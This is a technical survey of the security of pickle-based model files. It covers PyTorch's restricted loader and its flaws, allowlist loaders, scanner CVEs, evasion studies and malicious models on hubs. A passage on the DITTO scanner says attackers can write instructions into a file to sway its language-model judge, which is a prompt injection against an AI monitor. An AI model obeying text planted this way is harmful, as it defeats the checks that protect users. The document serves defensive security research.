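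PyTorch usually stores a tensor's raw numbers outside the pickle, where they cannot call anything, so only a small part of the file can run code. The first tensor in the tutorial's language model has 525,336,576 numbers of two bytes each, or about 1.05 gigabytes, and a few dozen pickle instructions rebuild it. However, PyTorch saves tensors from some specialised devices inside the pickle itself. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has also restricted by default what the pickle can import.

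Other tools have the same problem because they build on pickle. Joblib, a Python package widely used to save models from the machine learning library scikit-learn, adds efficient handling of large arrays. Dill adds support for objects that pickle normally can't save, such as functions defined in the middle of a program, and can store their code in the file. Neither addition makes loading safer, because both packages still run a pickle machine that can import and call functions. The file's name may not show that it uses pickle.

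### What a checker can decide

The first question in LangSec is whether a program can recognize valid input. A program can easily do so for pickle's instruction syntax, because each argument has a fixed length, ends at a line break, or follows a field that gives its length. The program can therefore split a file into instructions in a single pass without a stack. The pickletools module does this with a short loop, and Kaitai's *Python pickle serialization format* provides a parser for the same syntax.

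Confirming that each instruction will have the inputs it needs takes somewhat more work, because the checker has to track the stack and which memo slots the file has filled. It can still do this in one pass. According to comments in Android's copy of pickletools, the module's disassembler, which prints a pickle's instructions without executing them, already does much of this checking.

The GLOBAL opcode looks up an object by name, and the object it finds depends on the packages installed on the computer and their versions. The same file can load on one computer and fail on another, so no grammar for the bytes alone can define which pickles will load.

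The pickle machine would be easy to analyse if it could not call outside code. It executes each instruction once, so it would always stop, and a checker could follow the instructions to learn what a file builds. Trail of Bits' researchers acknowledge that the lack of loops and conditions makes the format look safe. They add that a pickle cannot rewrite itself while it runs, because the machine keeps its instructions separate from the data it writes. But the outside functions that the machine calls have none of these limits.

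Some of the functions a pickle file can call will run any text as a Python program, so a pickle file can run any Python program. Rice's theorem therefore applies to pickle files, and no algorithm can always determine what loading one will do.

What an arbitrary pickle will do is undecidable, but a checker can still approve the small tensor file. The file imports a function that attaches numbers to a tensor, a class that marks a data type and an ordinary dictionary class. A checker such as PyTorch's restricted loader only has to determine whether every import is on a list of known ones.

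Pickle also conflicts with LangSec's rule of full recognition before processing. The machine executes instructions as it reads them and, as Trail of Bits' researchers note, can start building an object while the rest of the file is still downloading. If the file ends early or contains an unknown opcode, Python reports an error but cannot undo calls the machine has already made. A program could check the complete sequence of instructions before executing any of them, but Python's standard loader does not. Python also ignores any bytes that follow the pickle.

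### Two decades of warnings

Kellas et al. and Ohayon et al. both trace public knowledge of pickle's danger to 2011, but Python's developers discussed it ten years earlier. In October 2001, Tim Peters reported in *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* that the documentation did not make pickle's security implications clear.

When loading a pickle, Python 2.2 checked whether a programmer had marked a function as safe before calling it. The *Security* page in Python's documentation at the time still warned against loading data of doubtful origin. It also said that Python's own module for web cookies loaded them as pickles by default, even though cookies come from the visitor's browser. The page called this "a huge security hole".

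In January 2003, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), called loading pickles from an untrusted source "insane" in *new features for 2.3?* and wanted to remove the safety check. Within weeks, van Rossum and Peters (2003) made a formal proposal in *PEP 307*, writing that the check "gives a false sense of security". Nobody had audited the code thoroughly enough to show that the check worked, and bugs in Python 2.2 made it easy to get around. The proposal argued that users were better off knowing that a protocol was insecure than trusting an unaudited one. Python 2.3 removed the check and put a warning in the documentation.

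The developers were probably right about the safeguard, but the change left users to protect themselves. They also saw no use for untrusted pickles that would justify the work of a full security analysis. Public model hubs later created such a use. Van Rossum did keep the interface that lets a program limit which classes a pickle can load, and safer loaders were later built on it.

Simon Willison (2009) pointed out in *Why Python Pickle is Insecure* that pickle is essentially an interpreter. Marco Slaviero gave a detailed account of the problem in the Black Hat talk *Sour Pickles* (2011). According to its abstract, earlier published attacks were only toy examples, and the talk included a survey of public Python code that loaded pickles unsafely. This is why later papers cite the 2011 talk, but it described how to exploit a weakness that the documentation had already disclosed.

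In 2021, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits applied the old warning about pickle files to machine learning when they released Fickling, a tool for analysing and modifying these files. Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which works out what the instructions would do without executing them and prints the result as a Python program. When its check finds nothing wrong, Fickling still warns that the file may be unsafe, even if the file contains only a simple list of numbers and text. The researchers found that none of the machine learning libraries they inspected limited what a pickle could load.

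They reported their concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021 and recommended a safer format. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. They added that they reviewed models on PyTorch's own hub for quality and usefulness but did not audit the code carefully for security.

Python's current documentation suggests signing pickle data with HMAC, a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. This works for a program that reads back its own files but does not suit a public hub, where publishers and downloaders share no secret key.

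### Why developers kept pickle

Pickle comes with Python and can save almost any Python object, whereas JSON by default handles only some of Python's basic types. Pickle inspects the object to find out what to save, so the programmer doesn't have to write a schema, or description of the data's structure, in advance. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer can therefore save a whole model with one command.

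In 2013, Python's developers debated adding a safer alternative to pickle. One suggested that JSON already filled this role. Eric Smith (2013) replied in *Adding a safe alternative to pickle in the standard library* that JSON did not support objects that refer back to themselves or, most importantly, arbitrary Python objects. PyTorch adopted pickle, whereas Torch, its predecessor in Lua, had its own file format. An early forum reply in *Is new serialization format documented?* describes the result as robust and consistent with Python's conventions, but with less control and no compatibility with Lua.

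Backward compatibility makes the format hard to restrict. Python's developers add opcodes but never remove them or change their meaning, so that old pickles remain readable. Python's default is now the fifth revision of the original format, but PyTorch's code from 2022 still defaulted to the second, which dates from 2003. The opcodes that import and call functions are older still, and removing them would break almost every existing file.

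These arguments are stronger for whole models and unfinished training runs than for weights. Weights are mostly names, shapes and numbers, and need no custom classes. Trail of Bits researchers argued in 2021 that PyTorch users could already extract the weights and store them in a simpler format, though they conceded that the loader would still need a description of the model's layers. Tensors that share data also need some extra handling, but a format can record that two names refer to the same numbers without calling a function.

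Pickle's use seems to be declining among new models, although many old files remain. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Repositories whose only model format was pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues' figure of 9.3% covers only repositories created from July 2025 onwards. The difference is only a rough guide to the trend because the studies may have identified pickle files differently; Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions.

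Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of the pickle files contain training settings rather than weights. A popular library saves these settings automatically, and many publishers upload the file along with the model. Someone who replaces the weight file with a safer one may therefore still leave a pickle in the repository.

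## Restricting what a pickle may call

The tensor file in the worked example uses only three names from outside the pickle virtual machine: a rebuild function, a storage class and a dictionary class. A loader could therefore accept only those names, without any change to the file format. Programmers call this restricted unpickling. Python supports it through the interface that van Rossum kept in 2003, which lets a program replace the step that looks up names. The list of accepted names is hard to choose. If it is too short, harmless models won't load, and if it contains one dangerous function, an attacker can call that function.

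### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has an option called `weights_only` that replaces Python's pickle machine with a stricter one. PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the source code of the replacement as of version 2.6.0, handles 34 opcodes, half of the 68 in the full format, and stops with an error at any other. It also narrows the opcodes that matter most for security:

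| Opcode | Python's standard machine | The weights-only loader |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports any function or class | Looks the name up in a table and never imports anything |
| REDUCE | Calls any function | Calls only listed functions and classes |
| NEWOBJ | Creates an object of any class | Creates objects only of listed classes |
| BUILD | Restores the state of any object | Restores only tensors, parameters, ordered dictionaries and objects of listed classes |
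| BINPERSID | Passes on any identifier | Refuses a tuple that does not identify a storage |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Imports a name taken from the stack | Rejects the file |

The table of names holds functions and classes already in memory. A name in the file can only select one of them, so a file cannot run a module's code by importing it. The default entries are PyTorch's tensor, storage and data types, about a dozen functions that rebuild various kinds of tensor, and a few ordinary Python types such as sets and complex numbers. According to a comment in the code, the developers included a PyTorch function that builds tensors from NumPy arrays but left out NumPy's own functions because PyTorch does not control that code.

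Because the loader rejects STACK_GLOBAL, every import appears in the file as plain text after a GLOBAL opcode. A program can list them all in one pass without executing anything, and PyTorch provides a function for this. According to PyTorch's documentation, the function can miss types that are created only during loading, such as some of NumPy's data types.

Users can add functions and classes to the list for the rest of the program or for one block of code. PyTorch rejects additions from four modules that give access to the operating system, but otherwise relies on the user's judgement. Libraries can also add to the list for their users. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, for example, documents a function that registers the classes of its Megatron training library with PyTorch.

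### The change of default

PyTorch introduced the `weights_only` option in 2022, in version 1.13, but left it off by default. According to PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, the original list covered only Python's basic types, tensors, parameters, storages and tensor sizes. PyTorch warned users from version 2.4 that the default would change, and turned the restriction on in version 2.6, in January 2025. The developers' notice, mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change*, illustrated the danger with the recent case of an intern at ByteDance who attacked model training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into saved model files.

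Files that contain only a dictionary of plain tensors still load. Files that contain a whole model, which PyTorch had long advised against saving, no longer load by default. Files with NumPy arrays or specialised tensors load only after the user lists the classes those files need. For an old file that contains a whole model, PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off, which is safe only if the user trusts the source.

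The error message gives the same two options. The first is to load the file again without the restriction, with a warning that this can run arbitrary code. The second is to list the missing class as allowed, which takes more work. An administrator who cannot edit a program can set an environment variable that forces the restriction on everywhere.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the default list is too short. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories whose only model format was pickle. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class that the list lacks. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 missing names accounted for all the refusals, many of them from NumPy and other major libraries.

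Some libraries avoid the errors by switching the restriction off in their own code. Flair, a text-processing library, does this because its models need classes that are not on PyTorch's allowlist. Loading a Flair model through Flair's own command therefore runs the unrestricted pickle machine, whatever PyTorch's default is.

### Two flaws in the loader

DepScope, a site that collects reports of software bugs, had 43 entries for PyTorch in August 2026. They include two flaws in the weights-only loader, which have different causes.

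CVE-2025-32434 affected PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Its entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, *PyTorch* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Zhou and Song (2025) explain in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files when the user had asked for weights only. The list of permitted calls restricted pickle but did not cover TorchScript, and Zhou and Song found flaws in TorchScript's engine that let such a file run code.

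The people most exposed had turned the option on for safety, because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had used it to fix a flaw that let a malicious model run code. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch &lt; 2.6.0* reproduces their later advisory, in which they acknowledge that the fix did not work with older versions of PyTorch.

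Version 2.10.0 fixed the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which affected all earlier versions, according to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*. A crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) attributes the flaw to missing checks on opcodes and on the description of storages. The code of version 2.6.0 checks that the opcodes for extending a list are applied to a list, but doesn't check that the pair of opcodes for adding dictionary entries is applied to a dictionary. The loader also failed to check that the size the file gave for a storage matched the data.

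The attacker could break the loader with a file whose imports were all on the allowlist but whose parts did not fit together.

In October 2025, three months before that advisory, PyTorch documented the option's limits. The option does not protect against files that exhaust the computer's resources, and memory corruption remains possible. A file can also load correctly and cause harm later. PyTorch's example is a pair of ordinary tensors that the user's code combines into a sparse tensor, which stores only the nonzero values and their positions. If the positions lie outside the tensor's bounds, the program may read or write the wrong memory.

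DepScope also lists an unfixed deserialization flaw in how version 2.10.0 loads pt2 files, another PyTorch format, so a safe default in `torch.load` does not make every other way of loading a PyTorch model safe.

### PickleBall and lists derived from source code

PyTorch uses one list of permitted calls for all models. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate list, or policy, for each model class. It needs the source code of the library that defines the class, but not the training program, which publishers rarely share.

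The policy has two parts. One lists everything a file may import, and the other lists the smaller set of functions it may call. To build them, PickleBall starts with the model's class and applies two rules:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits importing and calling the function that the method returns, then examines the types of that function's arguments.
- If it has none, PickleBall permits importing the class, then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes.

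PickleBall examines each class only once, so the process always ends. In the small library described earlier, the model class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits the class and moves on to its one attribute, a tensor. The tensor class has a `__reduce__` method, which returns the function that reads weights from a file. The finished policy therefore permits two imports and one call.

Python makes this analysis imprecise, because a program can attach a value of any type to an object at any time. PickleBall may therefore leave out of its policy a class that a harmless model needs. When a file imports something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the program later uses the placeholder. Many models load this way because the missing part is left over from training, such as settings that the program never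 reads again.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face, made with 16 libraries. They counted a model as loaded only if it gave the same output for a test input as it did under Python's standard machine. The table compares the result with PyTorch's default list.

| Library | Models tested | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
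| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| All | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries whose models the default list always refuses. Of its 51 failures, 44 are YOLO models that refer to the same code both with and without the library's name in front. A human reviewer could probably resolve most of these. The two MeloTTS models failed because the library loads another pickle file while the model is running.

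Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious files in the test. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers wrote the other two to get past scanners. All 84 call functions that no model needs, such as one that runs system commands. None of them uses only permitted functions to do harm, so the result covers the kinds of attack already in use but does not show whether the loaders would stop an attacker who knows the policy.

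PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to generate a policy, and a library's developers would need to regenerate it only when their code changes. It added a median of 1.75% to loading time compared with pickle's Python implementation, which is slower than the usual C one. The researchers had to edit five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis software could not read some of Python's newer features.

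### A proposal for Python itself

Both of these loaders control which functions a pickle can name. *We May Have Finally Fixed Python's 25-Year-Old Vulnerability*, by the programmer iyehuda, instead proposes controlling what any function can do while a pickle is loading. This would require changes to the Python interpreter.

Python already reports sensitive operations, such as opening a file or starting another program, to monitoring functions called audit hooks. The modified interpreter also counts the pickle loads in progress. A count works better than an on-off flag because one pickle can load another. The hook blocks any sensitive operation reported while the count is above zero.

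The first version used a denylist, which failed in several ways. Pickle has to import modules, which involves listing folders, reading files and executing code, so the denylist had to permit all three. A malicious file could also arrange for its code to run after loading had finished. Python did not report some risky operations to the hooks.

The revised version lifts the block during imports and a few other steps that the author considers safe. At all other times it permits only three reported operations: finding a class, reading an attribute and creating an array. The author says it stops at least 32 pickle vulnerabilities from the previous year and typically slows Python programs by less than 0.8%.

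The author calls the work experimental and not ready for production. It blocks only operations that Python or a library reports, so an unsafe function in a library that reports nothing would still run. It also doesn't cover the version of pickle written in Python, which the interpreter uses when the C version is missing. Imports run without the block, so a module can still do something harmful when a program imports it. The strict rule would also break some legitimate pickles, including the text reader in Python's documentation that reopens its file.

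### What the list has to guarantee

An allowlist makes pickle much easier to analyse. The machine has no loops, so if every listed function finishes and does no harm, whatever its arguments, loading a file will also finish. However, the file's author chooses the arguments, and a function written for a library's own use may never have had to handle hostile ones. For example, PickleBall permits the small library's reading function because harmless models need it, but the policy does not restrict which file the function opens.

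Some functions that a pickle may call can load another pickle. NVIDIA's documentation describes a replacement for one of these, an internal PyTorch function that loads a tensor from a string of bytes. The replacement applies the weights-only restriction to those bytes as well. An allowlist that permitted the original function would restrict the outer pickle but not the inner one.

Reviewing a few dozen functions for such problems is feasible, but PickleBall's policies are far longer. Its policy for YOLOv11 permits 1,816 imports and 61 calls, although the models in the test used only 63 imports and 11 calls. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might chain permitted functions to cause harm, as attackers of ordinary programs do with code already in memory. They knew of no such attack on models and left open whether one is possible.

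A list of names also works only if each name leads to the intended function. PyTorch's table ties each name directly to one function or class. PickleBall compares names when a file makes a call, so it has to stop files from renaming an imported object to match a permitted function. Kellas and colleagues cite earlier research that found ways around hand-written restricted loaders. Some of these bypasses let a file start from a permitted object and follow its attributes to a forbidden one.

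The weights-only loader also checks each instruction just before executing it, so it can call several allowed functions before it reaches an import that it refuses. If any allowed function is harmful, the refusal may come too late. PyTorch already has a function that lists a file's imports without executing them, and running it first would catch any forbidden import written in the file before the loader built any objects.

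## Pickle scanners and how often they miss malicious files

A restricted loader protects only the people who use it. Model hubs need a check they can run once, when a file arrives, without knowing which program will later open it. They therefore use scanners, which inspect a file and judge whether loading it is safe. Like restricted loaders, most pickle scanners rely on lists of function names, but the scanners attach a warning to the file and leave the decision to the user.

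### How a scanner reaches a verdict

A typical scanner finds the pickle stream inside a file, reads its instructions without executing them, and notes each function or class that the file would import. It compares these names with a denylist, which forbids the names on it and permits all others, or with an allowlist, which does the opposite. Three open-source scanners apply the idea differently:

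- ModelScan, from Protect AI, uses a denylist. It also covers Keras files and TensorFlow's SavedModel.
- picklescan, by the developer Matthieu Maitre, has one list of dangerous names and another of harmless ones. It reports a name on neither list as suspicious.
- Fickling, the Trail of Bits tool, runs several checks on the Python program that it reconstructs from the pickle. Its default allowlist contains only a few of Python's built-in types, while a separate denylist covers dangerous modules.

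*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners that Hugging Face runs: its own version of picklescan, commercial scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, and two general antivirus services, ClamAV and VirusTotal. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the site shows the most severe verdict from any scanner, so one scanner's false alarm becomes the final label. This rule doesn't help when every scanner has the same gap. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two attack files in Skops, a format for scikit-learn models that none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe".

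In a recent sample of popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found 8,859 files with a Hugging Face pickle verdict. Hugging Face rated 5,840 of them safe and 2,998 "caution", which leaves the user to judge the listed imports. It rated the other 21 unsafe, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found nothing malicious.

Other scanners run the file in an isolated environment and record its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Even if a file disguises the name of a function, it still has to make a system call to start a program. But these scanners record only what happens during the test, so a malicious file may pass if it delays its attack or doesn't attack when it detects a virtual machine.

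### Missing names and hidden names

Picklescan's first CVE, in February 2025, arose because its denylist omitted pip, Python's package installer. A pickle could use pip to fetch a malicious package without the scan detecting it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025). Version 0.0.21 added pip to the list, and according to Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1716*, version 0.0.22 added more names. Similar CVEs followed for picklescan and Fickling.

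| Record published | Scanner | Entry | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025 | picklescan | CVE-2025-1716 | The list lacked the package installer |
| 10 September 2025 | picklescan | GitHub advisory | The check matched only exact module names, so related names passed |
| 16 December 2025 | Fickling | CVE-2025-67747 | The list lacked functions that load compiled code |
| 16 December 2025 | Fickling | CVE-2025-67748 | The list lacked a module for controlling terminals |
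| 9 January 2026 | Fickling | CVE-2026-22606, 22607 and 22609 | The list lacked several more standard modules, including a profiler |
| 17 June 2026 | picklescan | CVE-2026-53874 | An attribute lookup hid a dangerous call |
| 23 June 2026 | picklescan | CVE-2026-56315 | The list lacked at least seven standard modules |
| 29 June 2026 | picklescan | CVE-2026-3490 | An unlisted lookup function could fetch any listed function |
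| 4 July 2026 | Fickling | CVE-2026-14534 | The list lacked three standard modules |
| 7 July 2026 | picklescan | PYSEC-2026-1788 | An error in reading imports could hide a name |

In most of these cases, a name was missing from the scanner's list. The fix for the two Fickling entries of December 2025, published by GCVE, and for the January ones, including GitLab's *CVE-2026-22607* (2026), was to add names to the list. After CVE-2026-22609, Fickling's developers added five modules, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1372* (2026). Six months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-14534* (2026) described three more missing modules and traced them to the same root cause as three earlier CVEs. The terminal module missing from Fickling's list was also missing from picklescan's, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1790* (2026).

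The other entries involve a dangerous name that the check misses. The September 2025 advisory listed by Vulners arose because picklescan compared full module names and let through modules closely related to a forbidden one. Python also has functions that take a name as text and return the object it refers to. If such a function is not on the denylist, the forbidden name appears in the file only as ordinary text. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes one such flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026) rates the broader one, CVE-2026-3490, 10 out of 10 for severity because a single unlisted function could bypass every entry on the list.

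The failure in the last row of the table came from a counting error, not from the list. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026), picklescan and ModelScan both miscounted when searching for the names that an import takes from the stack. Because they share this error, checking one scanner against the other would not reveal it.

By July 2026, picklescan had 58 CVEs, a few of which concern archives and file names rather than lists. The total is a misleading guide to the pace of discovery. *picklescan*, an online list of the scanner's flaws, shows 30 entries published between 23 June and 4 July, 29 of them with 2025 CVE numbers. One, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71366* (2026), covers a flaw fixed in version 0.0.28, and the later version 0.0.30 was out by September 2025. Much of the summer's burst may therefore be late publication of older flaws.

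Fickling's July 2026 entry was more serious than a wrong label because the tool can also load files. Its loading function checks a file and passes it to Python's ordinary pickle machine if the check finds nothing, so a name the denylist missed led directly to running the file. Fickling also had an allowlist of known machine learning modules to catch what the denylist missed, but a bug disabled it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14535* explains that an earlier check marked every import as already reported, and the allowlist check skipped imports with that mark.

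### Why another name is always missing

A denylist works only if it contains every function an attacker could use, in Python itself and in every package on the victim's computer. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always identify these functions correctly. People can still review functions one at a time, but there are a great many to review.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents PickleCloak, a tool that searched Python's standard library, NumPy, SymPy and pandas for functions that pass their arguments on to a dangerous operation. A language model then wrote a test file for each candidate, and the researchers kept the files that worked. This gave 104 usable functions, and manual work added 29, for a total of 133. About half can run arbitrary code, and most of the rest can read or write files. These functions need not be bugs in their libraries, because a profiler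 or debugging tool can legitimately run code that it receives as text.

A list of names also cannot keep up with PyPI, the public index of Python packages, because anyone can publish there and new packages appear every day. Pradhan and colleagues searched PyPI for the word "execute" and quickly collected 20 packages that could run code for them.

Developers have tried broader entries. One picklescan advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1785*, recommends forbidding certain modules entirely instead of function by function. This closes more gaps per entry, but harmless models use some of the same functions. For example, popular image models in the YOLO family rebuild themselves with Python's function for reading an object's attributes, which is also useful to attackers. A list can record only a function's name, not what a file does with it.

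An allowlist would avoid the problem of missing names, but a hub receives files from hundreds of libraries that keep changing. Liu and colleagues argue that no single allowlist could be stable across them, and that harmless models would set off constant alarms. Fickling's results support this. Its default allowlist lacks the machine learning packages that ordinary models mostly import from, so it could flag nearly every harmless model. It could still pass a malicious file that used an obscure standard library module because, according to a record of its July 2026 flaw, one of its checks exempts Python's standard library, where Fickling depends on the denylist.

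### Testing scanners with evasive files

Liu and colleagues tested their 133 functions against picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of picklescan and Protect AI's online scanner. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the functions, and the other three missed all or nearly all of them.

A separate test used an obvious system command, which every scanner recognizes, and varied how the file wrapped the pickle in archives and compression. The test covered 22 ways that five machine learning frameworks load a pickle, and all four scanners missed the command in 19 of them. There were also nine errors that a file could trigger to make a scanner stop early, and seven of these got past all four scanners. Longer lists of dangerous names would not have helped in these tests, because the scanners never got as far as reading the names in the file.

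Protect AI updated its scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. The open-source tools improved little. When Pradhan and colleagues ran the latest versions on 57 of the PickleCloak files, picklescan caught seven and ModelScan caught none.

A study published in July 2026 introduced three attacks, together called ShadowPickle. One uses a public package that can run code, and another uses a module that the attacker ships with the model. In the strongest, the victim installs a package that replaces a trusted module with the attacker's version, so the pickle names only functions that allowlists permit. The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 popular text-generation models and collected 3,000 harmless models.

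picklescan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000 malicious files. Fickling flagged all of them, along with 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer, which watches system calls, caught 2,681 without a false alarm. PyTorch's weights-only loader refused every file of the first two kinds but only 39 of the 1,000 that relied on a replaced module.

The study's main figure, a 63% evasion rate for the strongest variant, is an average over these five tools, but none of them had a rate close to that. Two missed every file, Fickling missed none, and the other two missed 96% and 18%. The study also counts ten scanners and four hubs as evaded. Five of the ten scanners are Hugging Face's, which were tested with only a few sample uploads. All five missed the strongest variant, although Hugging Face's picklescan marked the other two variants as suspicious. Of the four hubs, only Hugging Face scanned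 the files. OpenCSG's scanner did not examine them, and GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models.

The bypass of the weights-only loader works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's package. The loader's table of permitted names protects the user only if the objects behind those names are genuine. But a Python package can run code while it installs, so an attacker who gets that far usually doesn't need the pickle. Hugging Face users do install packages on a publisher's instructions, but the researchers found only 31 files that list packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. A patch that checks whether someone has tampered with the Python environment improved the loader's results.

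### Judging what a file does

Because a name alone is weak evidence, some newer scanners examine other features of a file. SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, ignores names and passes the relative frequency of each opcode in a file to a classifier trained on labelled examples. The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. Their best classifier reached an F1 score of 90 out of 100, while the existing scanners scored between 7 and 63. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The classifier also caught all nine evasive files that the team rebuilt from the PickleCloak study.

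The classifier did worse on files from another source, the set that Kellas and colleagues built for PickleBall. It flagged about 39% of the harmless files there and scored 81, while picklescan scored 87. A classifier of this kind learns what the files in its training set look like, and its output doesn't show which part of a file is suspicious.

DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, lets the machine learning framework open the file as usual and intercepts the pickle stream when the framework would execute it, so the scanner reads the same bytes as the loader. It then goes through the instructions, recording each risky import and call instead of performing it. It discards the routine steps and uses a language model to judge whether the remaining calls make sense for rebuilding a model.

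The team tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO scanned all of them, caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan failed to scan a fifth of the files and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones it scanned. Two of the malicious files used a weakness the team had discovered. Pickle can refer to a function by number, through a registry that may change during loading. ModelScan missed the function in both files.

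These results depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. In seven of the 20 false alarms over three runs, the model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. The attacker also writes part of the text the model reads and can include instructions to the model. The researchers tried this once and DITTO still caught the file, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. In LangSec's terms, the scanner passes untrusted input to a program whose input language nobody can define.

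*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which runs a model and monitors its system calls. One call to PyTorch's loading function can produce thousands of system calls even for a harmless file, so ModelShield traces each one to the model operation that caused it. It then compares the sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In the test, it caught all 29 published evasion variants and raised no false alarms on the PickleBall files, but it missed files whose harmful code never ran.

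### Malicious models on public hubs

Large sweeps of the hubs have found few malicious models. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a scanner built with the Chinese financial company Ant Group, which ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face. MalHug extracts the code from model files and dataset-loading scripts, then traces how data moves through it. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, it found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts. Some gave the attacker remote control, and others stole browser passwords or collected system information.

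Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and identified two as real malware. One had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times before ModelShield detected it.

This comes to roughly one malicious model in 7,700 in the earlier sweep and one in 3,500 in the later one. The rates are lower bounds, since each sweep counts only what its own scanner found. They also don't measure how many people loaded the files.

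### Why the scores disagree

Published results for the same scanner vary widely. The table gives the share of files each scanner flagged, which would ideally be 100% for malicious files and 0% for harmless ones. The figures for the MalHug files come from Pradhan and colleagues, those for the SafePickle and PickleBall sets from Ohayon and colleagues, and the rest from the studies that introduced the tools. The DITTO figures cover only files that a scanner could read.

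| Test files | Kind | picklescan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug (85) | Malicious | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| SafePickle (79) | Malicious | 97% | 100% | 57% |
| DITTO (92) | Malicious | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| ModelShield's finds (41) | Malicious | 56% | 29% | 80% |
| DITTO (959) | Harmless | 29% | 5% | 99.5% |
| SafePickle (648) | Harmless | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| PickleBall (255) | Harmless | 7% | 100% | 43% |

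Some of the variation comes from the test files, since a set full of YOLO models will produce many alarms and a set of plain weights will produce few. The studies also appear to count alarms differently. picklescan has a middle verdict for unknown names, and the DITTO study counted it as a detection when picklescan flagged an unknown import. In the ShadowPickle study, which used unknown packages in a third of its malicious files, picklescan scored zero on both harmless and malicious files. A detection rate for picklescan therefore means little without the test set and the rule for counting alarms.

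Malicious files are so rare that even a scanner with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 28 files in every 100,000 are malicious, as in the ModelShield sweep. A scanner that catches all 28 and wrongly flags 0.7% of the others will raise about 700 false alarms. At picklescan's false-positive rate of 28.7% on the DITTO set, there would be almost 28,700, or about a thousand for each malicious file. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless. Liu and colleagues call this a "cry wolf" effect, in which users see so many warnings about harmless imports that they stop reading them.

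### What scanning is worth

Pickle scanners are fast enough for a hub to run. In the DITTO study, the three list-based scanners took about a fifth of a second per file, while DITTO took four seconds. ModelShield's median was 12 seconds. A single scan serves everyone who downloads the file, including people who have never heard of pickle.

Scanning also stops attackers who don't try to hide. Most of the MalHug files call functions that every denylist contains, and picklescan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85. Scanning is also useful where software still needs pickle. When Liu and colleagues reported an unsafe loading path in NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, the company agreed that the problem was valid but postponed the fix for a year because it would have made the application unusable.

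Scanners are hard to rely on because Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are free to download, so a careful attacker can keep changing a file until it passes all three before uploading it. Some attackers have already built files to evade scanners. Ohayon and colleagues collected samples from an incident on Hugging Face in which the attackers deliberately corrupted the end of the pickle stream, so that the harmful code ran first and the corruption interfered with the scanners. In another malicious file, a scikit-learn model, the visible imports looked normal, and only ClamAV marked it as suspicious.

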